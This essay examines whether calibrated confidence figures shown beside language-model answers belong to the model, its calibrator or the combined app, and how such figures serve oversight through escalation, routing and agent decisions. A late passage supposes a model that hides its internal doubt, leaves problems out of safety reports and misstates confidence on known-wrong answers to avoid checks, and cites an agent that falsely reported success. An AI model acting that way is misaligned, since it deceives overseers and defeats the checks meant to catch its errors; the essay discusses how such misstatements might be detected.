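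One reply is that copying people's confidence would have made GPT-3 badly calibrated, because it did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. It also didn't simply repeat its token probabilities. On the questions with many answers, its stated confidence had a better Brier score (0.220) than the token probabilities (0.374) or a constant (0.341). On multiplication and division, though, the token probabilities did better than the stated confidence (0.104 against 0.155), and the constant did about as well as the stated confidence.

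Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had learned a simple rule, such as being less sure about longer numbers. A classifier that saw only the number of digits, the operation and the number format scored 0.177 on multiplication and division, against 0.127 for GPT-3 in this comparison. On the questions with many answers, the scores were close, at 0.297 for the classifier and 0.290 for GPT-3. GPT-3 also became nearly as well calibrated with only 50 labelled examples in its prompt and no change to its weights. Fifty examples seem too few to teach the model what makes arithmetic hard for it, so it probably already had features related to its errors.

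I think these replies work fairly well against the idea that the model imitates people. But training also gives it labels to imitate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might have received a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model that learns such labels may only be reproducing its past accuracy on each type of question, as the topic calibrator did for geography and chemistry. That accuracy is a fact about the model, but the model can reproduce it without assessing the answer at hand.

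### Evidence of self-assessment

The clearest way to tell self-assessment from a recited record is to change what the model knows. If someone teaches the model facts about a drug, its confidence in answers about that drug should rise without further calibration training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Training on new knowledge raised accuracy on the affected questions from 0.680 to 0.966, but the model's judgment of which questions it could answer did not match what it knew until the researchers trained that judgment separately. A judgment that, once trained, followed later changes in the model's knowledge without being retrained would be better evidence of self-assessment.

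Models' confidence also seems to depend partly on how well known a subject is, as one would expect of imitation. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. The ratings also reflected some self-assessment, though not much. Among obscure subjects, models were more confident about facts they had known beforehand, but this explained only about 2% of the variation. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more with fame (0.31) than with knowledge (0.21), while Claude's correlated equally with both.

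Another test is whether the calibration transfers to new material, where a memorised record should be little use. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), training raised the correlation between models' confidence and their accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, but the test questions came from the datasets used in training. The comparison also overstates the effect of training, because the researchers read confidence from the models' text before training and with a probe afterwards. Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on subjects absent from its training, and on a second task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The table shows the AUROC of its stated confidence.

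| Test | Before training | Trained to rate answers | Trained to compare questions | Trained to do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medical questions | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Legal questions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to rate answers helped a little on the new subjects, although the expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Training to rate answers did not improve how well the model compared questions, or vice versa. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learns two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one uncertainty. The model may instead have one internal estimate but need separate training to use it for each kind of output. Training on both tasks together improved both in GPT-4.1-mini but made Llama-3.1-70B worse at comparing questions.

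Transfer alone can't show that calibration is the model's own, because external predictors can transfer too. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained a separate predictor to estimate a probe's output after a model answers, using the model's hidden state from before the answer. The predictor worked on new datasets in the same domain, although the model's weights never changed.

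The most direct evidence would be an effect on choices that the training did not reward. Guo and colleagues used their model's stated confidence to decide when to search for documents, and this system answered more questions correctly than systems that always or never searched. But a rule outside the model triggered the search, so the result shows that the stated confidence is useful without showing that the model itself uses it.

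They also trained a model to insert a warning marker in its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. A model with a chance p of being right therefore does better to insert the marker when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), that is, when p is below 57%. After training, the model inserted the marker in 59% of its wrong answers, up from 38%. Its choice depends to some extent on the risk of error, but the training rewarded that same choice. A model with its own estimate should also look up more drugs and decline more bets when that estimate is low, without separate training for each.

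### A person trained by feedback

Suppose a pharmacy student takes a marked quiz every day and states her confidence in each answer. At first she is right on only 62% of the answers she is 95% sure of. After some months her confidence matches her results. We would still call the improved judgment hers, although the marks came from a teacher. Most of what people know came from outside them, so a model's confidence can't be disqualified as its own just because an answer key helped to shape it.

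We call the student's judgment her own because it now guides what she does and changes with what she knows. She rereads the chapters she is unsure of, asks a colleague before dispensing an unfamiliar drug, and becomes more confident about a topic after studying it, even before the next quiz confirms that she has improved. A classmate might have learned only to write "60%" beside every question about drug interactions. His confidence ratings could be just as well calibrated on the quizzes, but he would keep writing 60% after mastering the subject and would dispense the drugs without asking anyone.

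Current trained models fall somewhere between the two students. Their confidence draws on information in their own hidden states and, unlike the classmate's habit, carries over to some new subjects. But it has transferred poorly from rating answers to comparing questions, and gaining new knowledge did not automatically correct a model's judgment of what it could answer. Training can therefore make an uncertainty the model's own, but a good calibration score after training doesn't show that it has. If the developers taught the app's model everything about the drug and it still wrote 62%, they would have moved their calibrator into the weights, but the 62% would not be the model's own uncertainty.

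## Can the uncertainty be credited to the model and calibrator together?

Students use the model through an app that shows the answer and the 62% on the same screen. Perhaps the 62% belongs to the composite system of model, calibrator and interface. We already attribute doubt this way with people. When a doctor doubts a diagnosis, we don't ask which region of her brain has the doubt, or object that another region would have been certain. If the composite has the uncertainty, it doesn't matter that the network contains no 62%.

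However, two things don't become one thinker just because they reach the user together. A notice on the doctor's door giving her success rate would reach patients along with her diagnosis, but the doubt it conveyed wouldn't be hers. Philosophers have accounts of how an outside object can become part of someone's mind and of how several people can form a single agent, and both can be applied to the app.

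### A notebook as part of a mind

Tetris players have to fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) count this use of the button as part of the player's thinking, because we would call the same process thinking if it happened in the head.

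Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and does the same. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

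Four features make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, and he automatically accepts what he finds. The information is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

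Suppose the model is Otto and the calibrator is his notebook.

| Condition | Corrected number goes only to the screen | Corrected number returns to the model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Not met: the app always runs the calibrator, but the model never consults it | Met if the app always inserts the number before the model replies |
| Easy access | Not met | Met: the number is in the text that the model reads |
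| Automatic endorsement | Not met: the model has nothing to accept | Depends on whether the model acts on the number |
| Past endorsement | Not met | Not met: the developers fitted the calibrator |

The calibrator that writes only to the screen meets none of the conditions. Clark and Chalmers also describe an extended mind as a two-way interaction, and here information flows only out of the model.

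When the calibrator's number is put back into the prompt, the main doubt is whether the model endorses it. The small models that Moon tested almost completely ignored a probability given in the prompt, so for them the calibrator would be like a notebook that Otto opens and disregards. Stronger models may do better, but the number reaches them as text, and a student could also type "you are right only 62% of the time". Unless the model can tell the two sources apart, accepting the number automatically means accepting it from anyone. The lack of past endorsement seems less serious, because a model never consciously endorsed what training put into its weights either.

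The student may fit Otto's role better than the model does. A student who always has the app at hand, consults it before every decision about a drug and accepts its numbers without question would meet the first three conditions. The 62% might then be part of the student's own mind, but that wouldn't make it the model's uncertainty or the app's.

### What the number has to do

Clark and Chalmers credit Otto with the belief because the notebook entry affects where he goes. Likewise, the 62% should affect what the composite does, not just appear on the screen.

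Suppose the app can look drugs up, and again loses one point for a lookup and ten for a wrong answer. Checking is then worthwhile below 90% confidence, so the developers could write a rule that starts a lookup whenever the corrected number is below that. As with Guo and colleagues' document search, the rule is outside the model, so it isn't evidence that the model uses an uncertainty. But the composite does use one, because the rule is part of it.

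One rule with a fixed cut-off shows only that the composite distinguishes high numbers from low ones. The composite's choices can reveal more if the penalty for a wrong answer varies. At a penalty of 2.5 points, the cut-off is 60%, so the app should answer without checking. At 3 points, the cut-off is 67%, so it should check. An app that does both behaves like someone whose confidence is between 60% and 67%. If the same number also determined when the app consulted a pharmacist and how strongly it worded its answers, a behaviourist would have good reason to call that number the composite's credence.

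Current engineering could meet these requirements. Millière and Buckner describe systems that combine language models with tools, databases and other programs. They also report the philosopher Patrick Butlin's view that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many of these combined systems arguably qualify, but an app that prints a percentage beside each answer and does nothing else with it would not.

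### Views that no member holds

A group can accept a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

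| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote directly on the sacrifice, they reject it unanimously. If they vote on the three considerations and derive the decision from the results, the group accepts it. Pettit argues that groups with a lasting purpose usually have to derive some of their judgments from others in this way, because they can't pursue that purpose effectively if their judgments contradict each other. When a group does this and acts on the result, he counts it as having a mind of its own, although it couldn't exist without its members.

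Neither part of the composite therefore has to hold the 62% view for the composite to hold it. The model gave B a probability of 0.95, and the calibrator has no view about drugs. The calibrator is more like the voting procedure in Pettit's example than like a voter. Changing the calibrator can change the confidence that results from the same raw score, just as changing the procedure can change the group decision that results from the same three sets of votes.

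List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares groups and AI systems more generally, as non-human agents that pursue goals. Pettit also requires an agent's attitudes to stay coherent over time, so that it gives up a belief when it meets contrary evidence and accepts what its other beliefs imply. The version of the app that used Platt scaling would fail this test if it corrected every probability separately, because the results wouldn't add up to 1. To meet Pettit's standard, the composite would have to compare its corrected probabilities on related questions and adjust those that conflict.

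It would also have to learn from its mistakes. If hundreds of students report that answers marked 62% were mostly wrong, an app with a fixed calibrator will keep showing 62% for similar answers. An app that checks the reports and refits its calibrator responds to the evidence, much as Clara did when she studied her record.

Pettit's account is also limited here because he thinks that groups of this kind form only yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of belief. The account can explain how a composite could judge that B needs checking. To credit the composite with 62% confidence, we would also need the pattern of its decisions at different costs.

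### Accuracy without honesty

A confidence number is accurate if it matches how often such claims are right, and a speaker is honest in giving it if it matches how sure they are. David was honest when he said he was 95% sure of his diagnoses, although he was right only 62% of the time.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the company behind the app finds that answers with a raw score near 0.95 are right 62% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the question is about a rare drug. If it keeps showing 62% beside all of them, its numbers are still calibrated, but when the student asks about a rare drug, the company is telling them something it doesn't believe.

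We can therefore test calibration without deciding who is speaking, but we can't test honesty that way. Ludwig writes in *Proxy Assertion* that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it, and allow their listeners to rely on it and to expect them to act accordingly. One person can assert something through another, as Barack Obama did in 2017 when a spokesman denied that Obama's White House had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. This works only if the person represented has authorised the spokesperson and the audience understands the arrangement.

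In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) doubt that current language models can make assertions themselves. In their view, an entity that makes assertions must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models trained to be correct may meet the first requirement but fail the second. People can still use such models to make assertions on their own behalf. The model and calibrator together seem no easier to sanction than the model alone, since a student who complains about the app, or stops paying for it, penalises the company.

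### Who asserts the 62%?

Suppose the app leaves the model's text unchanged, so that the student reads "The answer is B, I'm certain" with "62%" beside it. The company chose to display the number and can take responsibility for it, so the company is most naturally seen as the one asserting it. It is presumably asserting that 62% of answers with similar scores are right, which it can believe without having considered this drug. A label such as "62% of answers like this are right" would make that clear, whereas "The AI is 62% sure" would credit the model with a confidence it doesn't have.

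It is harder to find someone who asserts that the answer is B. The company has no belief about the question, and the model may not be able to make assertions. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies can't fill responsibility gaps, and that responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The company's percentage avoids much of this problem because it is a statement about the app's record.

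A second possibility is to change the words to fit the corrected number. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) sample 20 responses to a question, group them by meaning and keep one from the largest group. They estimate confidence in that response, for example from the group's share of the samples, and correct the estimate by Platt scaling. They also built a list of hedging phrases, from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", and recorded how confident each one sounds. The system finds the five phrases closest to the corrected confidence and passes them to an editing model, which is instructed to rewrite the response by adjusting only the tone and keeping the meaning. In the student's app, "The answer is B" might become "It's probably B".

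Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models. When they used the spread of sampled answers as the source of confidence, the calibration error of the wording fell by 50% on MMLU, 59% on a reading test and 45% on TruthfulQA. The rewritten responses were also better calibrated than those of models instructed to hedge when unsure. Some of the gain may come from the design, because the same three small language models rated both the hedging phrases and how confident the rewritten responses sounded. Their ratings agreed well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.85), but their instructions included human ratings of such phrases as a guide.

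The paper also reports large gains in "faithfulness", but it uses the word for how little a reader would be surprised to learn whether the answer was right. It treats readers' impressions of a response as if they were α observations that the answer is right and β that it is wrong, which defines a curve called a Beta distribution. It then adds the true outcome as one more observation and calculates

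surprise = (α + β) × distance between the new curve and the old one

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose α + β is 10. A response that sounds 90% sure scores 3.7 if it is wrong and 0.05 if it is right, while one that sounds 62% sure scores 0.8 and 0.3. If such answers are right 62% of the time, the averages are about 1.5 and 0.5, so the hedged wording is better.

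This calculation doesn't depend on the model's own uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues describe the goal as confidence "consistent with the model's actual uncertainty", but they score the wording only against whether the answer was right. If the model was certain of B, rewriting its answer as "I think it's probably B" would improve the score but misreport the model's certainty.

The rewritten sentence therefore isn't the answering model's assertion. The model didn't authorise anyone to speak for it, and the editor adjusted the tone without assessing the answer. The company did authorise the editing, so the hedge is best understood as the company's statement. But one of Ludwig's conditions for speaking through a proxy is that the audience understands the arrangement, and a student who reads "I think" as the model admitting a doubt doesn't understand it.

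In a third design, the app tells the model its corrected score before the model gives its final answer. The model drafts "B", the calibrator lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.62, and the app adds a note to the prompt that drafts like this one are right 62% of the time. The model can then look the drug up, consider D again or warn the student. Yeh and colleagues tested something slightly similar when they gave the editing model the corrected distribution instead of a list of phrases. Its wording followed the intended confidence less closely than with the list, so a model given a number doesn't reliably find words to match. However, the editing model was only adjusting the tone and couldn't otherwise act on the number.

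If the model can assert anything, this design gives it the best chance of honestly saying that it is about 62% sure. But it might just repeat the figure. Researchers could test this by changing the note from 62% to 90% and leaving the draft alone. A model that had adopted the number would look up fewer drugs and give fewer warnings. If only the percentage in its answer changed, it would be relaying the company's number.

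A model that does act on the note can make the note out of date. Suppose 62 of 100 drafts are right, and the model rechecks them all and corrects 20 of the 38 errors. Then 82% of its final answers are right, and it would be underconfident if it still wrote 62%. The developers could fit another calibrator to the final answers, but if they told the model the new figure, its answers might change again.

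### Contradictory and replaceable parts

An app that shows "I'm certain" beside "62%" seems to contradict itself. The composite could still have a view, since Pettit's groups can also include members who disagree with the group. But the group has a procedure that settles which view it acts on, and the app may not. Suppose the student asks a follow-up question about the dose, and the model reads its earlier "I'm certain" and recommends a dose without any warning. The composite has then acted on the model's certainty rather than its own 62%. Rewriting the first answer prevents this only if the app also puts the rewritten version in the conversation the model reads.

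Another objection is that the company could replace the calibrator. The app might then show 74% for the same answer, even though the model had not changed. Yeh and colleagues made such replacements by fitting a calibrator on each of their three tests and using it on the other two. Calibration improved on average in every combination, and sometimes a calibrator fitted on a different test did better than one fitted on the same test. So even a good corrected number can depend on which questions the developers happened to use to fit the calibrator.

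This is a strong reason not to credit the number to the model, but a weaker reason not to credit it to the model and calibrator together. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, whose body is exactly like Otto's but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he has a different belief. They also answer the worry that outside resources are too easy to detach, arguing that if people could plug extra memory into their brains, it would be part of their thinking for as long as it was plugged in.

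The reason the number changed matters more. If the company replaced the calibrator after grading thousands of new answers, the composite's confidence rose from 62% to 74% in response to evidence, as Pettit requires when an agent changes its view. If someone installed the wrong file, the confidence rose without any evidence to support the change.

Twin Otto's case also depends on his walking to a different street. If the app only displays its confidence, replacing the calibrator changes only the number on the screen. But if the app looks up drugs whenever its confidence is below 67%, it will look up the drug at 62% and not at 74%.

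## When does the source of a confidence number matter for oversight and trust?

If a blood-pressure monitor always reads ten points too high, a nurse can subtract ten and treat patients as well as with an accurate monitor. Whether the corrected figure counts as the monitor's own makes no difference to the patients.

The company behind the student's app could use confidence in the same way, by sending every answer with a confidence below 0.8 to a pharmacist. Answer B would skip this check at the model's raw confidence of 0.95 but not at the corrected 0.62. As with looking a drug up, checking is worthwhile when the expected harm from an error is greater than the burden of the check. A cut-off of 0.8 is right if the harm from an error is five times the burden of a check and the pharmacist always finds the error. This is true whether the confidence came from the model, a calibrator or a table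 of past results.

Shen built a system of this kind for small open models, using stated confidence corrected by Platt scaling. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the cut-off for accepting an answer was 70.2%. The calibrator lowered the model's stated confidence in one correct answer from 100% to 94%, and the system accepted it. It lowered the confidence in a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence from 90% to 69.6%, so the system referred that question to a person.

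Shen's procedure allows a cut-off only if graded answers show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate above it stays within a limit. For a single cut-off chosen in advance and a 10% limit, 29 graded answers without an error would be enough. With a 20% limit, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified, and with a 10% limit none did. Like a conformal guarantee, the procedure's guarantee assumes nothing about the model but holds only if new questions resemble the graded ones.

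### Deciding which answers to escalate

Developers can also send doubtful answers to a larger model. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answer 250 grade-school mathematics problems ten times each. They then sent the 12-billion-parameter version the problems on which the small model's answers disagreed most. Semantic entropy, which measures this disagreement, identified the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. When they escalated 56% of the problems, 52.8% of the final answers were right, compared with 43.5% when they escalated the same number at random. The larger model alone got 48.4% right. The combination did better because it kept some of the small model's correct answers to problems that the larger model would have got wrong.

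The paper is mainly about five mistakes in evaluating such systems, several of which the researchers had made themselves. One is failing to compare results with a measure of question difficulty. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but counting the digits and operations in each problem gave 0.839 and 0.830. On the grade-school problems, a measure of difficulty scored only 0.649, so the variation among the model's answers did add information there.

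It is also a mistake to confuse whether the small model is wrong with whether escalating would help. The AUROC for predicting whether escalating would help was only 0.734, because the larger model may be wrong too. A human reviewer may not know the answer either. If no pharmacist could answer a question, low confidence is a reason to withhold the model's answer, but not to send the question to a pharmacist.

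Researchers can also test on questions where choosing well which ones to escalate adds little accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, perfect escalation would have given 67.7% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for always using the larger model. Researchers can overlook the cost of sampling too. If an answer costs 1 unit from the small model and 12 from the larger one, ten samples per question plus the escalations cost 16.7 units, more than the 12 units of always using the larger model. Taking five samples reduced the cost to 11.6 units with similar accuracy.

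The last mistake is to generalise from one test. A method that takes less compute used stored results on similar questions to predict whether the larger model would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.908 on the arithmetic problems, where similar questions were equally hard, but 0.518 on the grade-school problems. The favourable result for semantic entropy comes from only one dataset and one pair of models.

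A rule that counts digits has no uncertainty, yet it chose which arithmetic problems to escalate as well as semantic entropy did. This supports the view that the source of a confidence number doesn't matter. But if an update taught the small model to do long sums, the rule would still escalate them.

### When the questions or the model change

The nurse's correction may be wrong for a new monitor, or for patients whose arms the cuff doesn't fit. Calibrators have the same weakness. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) trained probes on English problems to predict whether a model would succeed. The probes still ranked many problems usefully in other languages, but the same number corresponded to different success rates across languages. A company that used English questions to set its cut-off at 0.8 would accept more errors in some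 languages than it intended.

The style of the language can matter too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical statements in several registers and found that, for one model, the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. A calibrator can even do harm when used on different data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the researchers moved it between mathematics datasets, although another version still helped.

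Calibrators also need to be fitted to the model. Among the combinations of model and test that temperature scaling could correct, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with one temperature for each test, and 0.072 with one for each combination.

Further training can affect the raw scores that a calibrator corrects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared how well such scores ranked outputs by quality before and after fine-tuning. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. This near-even split may be partly an artefact, because the published results for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal and opposite, such as 0.209 and −0.208. This would happen if the researchers had scored entropy, which is high when a model is unsure, as if it were confidence. An improvement in one measure would then count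 as a decline in the other. Confidence scores are still worth testing again after fine-tuning, since a single extra round of training lowered the ranking score by as much as 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of a changing model in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They took snapshots that developers had saved while training open models, and trained an add-on to make the early ones produce calibrated confidence statements. They then applied the add-on to later snapshots, which had more knowledge. To see whether confidence followed the change in knowledge, they looked separately at questions that one later snapshot answered correctly and another incorrectly.

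| Source of confidence, Olmo 3 32B on trivia | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, questions where knowledge changed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence copied from an earlier snapshot | 0.832 | 0.500 |
| Add-on trained on earlier snapshots | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Agreement between the current snapshot's answers | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| Add-on trained on the later snapshots | 0.898 | 0.827 |

The first row shows that an overall score can mislead. Confidence copied from an old version scores well overall because most of what the model knows hasn't changed, but it is useless for questions where the update made a difference. On those questions, the add-on trained on earlier snapshots did slightly worse than a rule that always trusted the later snapshot (0.712). The gaps were smaller in the other two models. On *Jeopardy* questions, the same kind of add-on did about as well as agreement between answers, or better.

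Wang and colleagues also tested the Generalized Correctness Model, the outside predictor that Xiao and colleagues had trained on several models' graded answers. It kept up with the smallest Olmo model but fell behind with the stronger ones, because it was less often able to answer the questions correctly itself. A developer who relies on an outside predictor may therefore need a better one each time the model improves.

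Some calibrators still work after a model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a learned calibrator carried over between stages of a model's training and often to models trained by other methods, though less reliably when training had changed the model more. Failures can also be limited to particular models. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) applied an outside predictor of success and failure to coding models that weren't in its training data. There was no general pattern of large differences between the models, but the predictor's confidence stayed about 14 percentage points too high when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini, and 11 points too high when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. A second benchmark didn't confirm either result.

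One practical reason to ask where a confidence number comes from is to learn what would make it wrong. If the number depends on the model's current knowledge, it may stay accurate when the model is updated, but if it depends on a record of past errors, someone has to update that record too.

### Agents that act before anyone sees the number

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching, running programs or sending messages. Suppose the company turns its app into an agent that prepares a patient's medication plan. The agent chooses drug B, works out the dose, checks how B interacts with the patient's other drugs and orders a supply. The pharmacist sees the calibrator's "62%" beside B, but the agent acted as if it were certain of B. It never looked B up, and all its later work depends on B being right.

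Agents can be very overconfident about whole tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. A calibrator could show 22% on a dashboard, but the agent would still decide whether to continue or ask for help as before.

Correcting the confidence in each step separately doesn't solve the problem either, as Lin and colleagues point out in their survey of uncertainty in agents. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and has a perfectly calibrated confidence of 90% in each. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent gets all ten steps right in 35% of tasks. That share rises to 90% if the errors all fall in the same tasks, and drops to zero if every task contains exactly one error. In their experiments on four models, with up to 50 steps,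 the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

Developers can instead give the corrected number to the agent. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, did this with Qwen3-8B on factual questions. The model could answer directly for a full point or look up documents first, which multiplied the reward for a right answer by a factor γ between 0.1 and 0.65. Looking up is the better choice when

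γ × chance of being right after a lookup > chance of being right without one

The model was right about 58% of the time when it always looked things up. With γ at 0.5, it should therefore look things up whenever its chance of being right without looking anything up is below about 29%. An isotonic calibrator reduced the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029, and the researchers put the corrected confidence in the prompt.

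Without that figure, the size of the penalty for a lookup had only a weak effect on how often the model looked things up. It tended to answer when it had a plausible candidate and to look things up otherwise. With the figure, it looked things up often when the penalty was small and rarely when it was large. The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, but the figure changed the model's behaviour, which a number merely displayed on a screen can't do. The small models that Moon tested mostly ignored a probability in their prompt, so developers need to check that their own agent uses the probability they supply.

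### Calibrated numbers and candid models

Suppose two models each write "95%" beside answers that are right 62% of the time. Nothing in the first model represents doubt. The second has an internal state that represents doubt and leads it to look drugs up, but it writes "95%" because its training rewarded confident answers. The same calibrator changes both figures to 62%, so you can't tell the models apart by testing the corrected numbers.

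The pharmacist checking the answers doesn't need to tell the models apart, but someone who relies on the models' other statements does. If the second model leaves out its doubts about drugs, it may also leave out a problem when it reports which safety checks it carried out, and nobody has fitted a calibrator to those reports.

An agent can falsely report success without being dishonest. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that almost always reported success, even when its solution was poor or wrong. It received an error message when its code failed but rarely any signal when its business decision was bad, so it may not have detected the problem. A calibrator could lower the confidence attached to its reports without showing whether the agent was unaware of its failures or concealing them. That distinction affects the remedy, because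 better feedback would help an unaware agent but might not help one that conceals failures it has already detected.

Calibration tests can also miss rare misstatements. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers, and 900 are right. If it also gave 90% to five answers it correctly represented as wrong, to avoid having them checked, accuracy at that level would fall from 90% to 89.6%, which is less than it often varies by chance. To detect such cases, overseers would have to compare the model's statements with the internal states that guide its actions, or grade the specific answers it had a reason to misstate.

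### How people use the number

People can learn to correct a confidence number themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw coloured dots for one second, then an AI's prediction of the most common colour and its confidence. In different conditions, that confidence was too high, too low or reversed (higher confidence meant lower accuracy). Participants adapted with experience in every condition.

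This ability could cause trouble when a company adds a calibrator. A student who has learned to treat the app's 95% as about 62% may discount the new 62% too and ignore a fairly good answer, so the company should announce the change. Many users won't have learned a correction, because they rarely find out whether an answer was right.

The confidence an AI displays can affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The effect on what people choose may be weaker. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and its effect depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

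Even an accurate number may not lead to good decisions, because people don't take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people tend to give too little weight to high probabilities and too much to low ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) added a layer based on this theory to a calibrated model and found that people's decisions improved. If readers act on 90% as if it were 70%, an app might have to show them more than 90% to get the decision that 90% would justify. The adjusted number may help readers, but it is no longer calibrated, and anyone who records it as a probability will be misled.

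### What developers should disclose

A developer should first say what produced the number, since many scores lie between 0 and 1 without being probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains that its probe's outputs are only scores, because the researchers trained the probe with the rarer class over-represented, which shifts the scale. Getting probabilities would require adding a calibrator and validating it separately. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends against presenting a model's confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task and deployment.

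Developers should also describe the questions they used to fit the calibrator, including their language and subject, and name the model version that answered them. They should say whether the model receives the corrected number, since otherwise a user may assume that an agent showing 62% is acting cautiously. And they should give the date of the last check. For the student's app, a suitable notice might read:

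> We found that 62% of past answers with similar scores were right. We calculated this from 4,000 graded pharmacology questions in English. The AI model does not see this figure. We last checked it on 1 November, using the current version of the model.

*AI, Take the Wheel* cites research on "model facts" labels, which already give some clinicians calibration information and helped them judge how far to trust a system. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers of general models disclose much less. Whether a law or technical standard requires such a notice may depend on whether the product is, for example, a study app or a medical device.

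A date is useful only if the company knows when the model has changed. If its supplier updates the model on 2 November without telling anyone, the notice will describe a version that students no longer use. The company would need either to have its supplier announce updates or to keep grading a sample of new answers itself.
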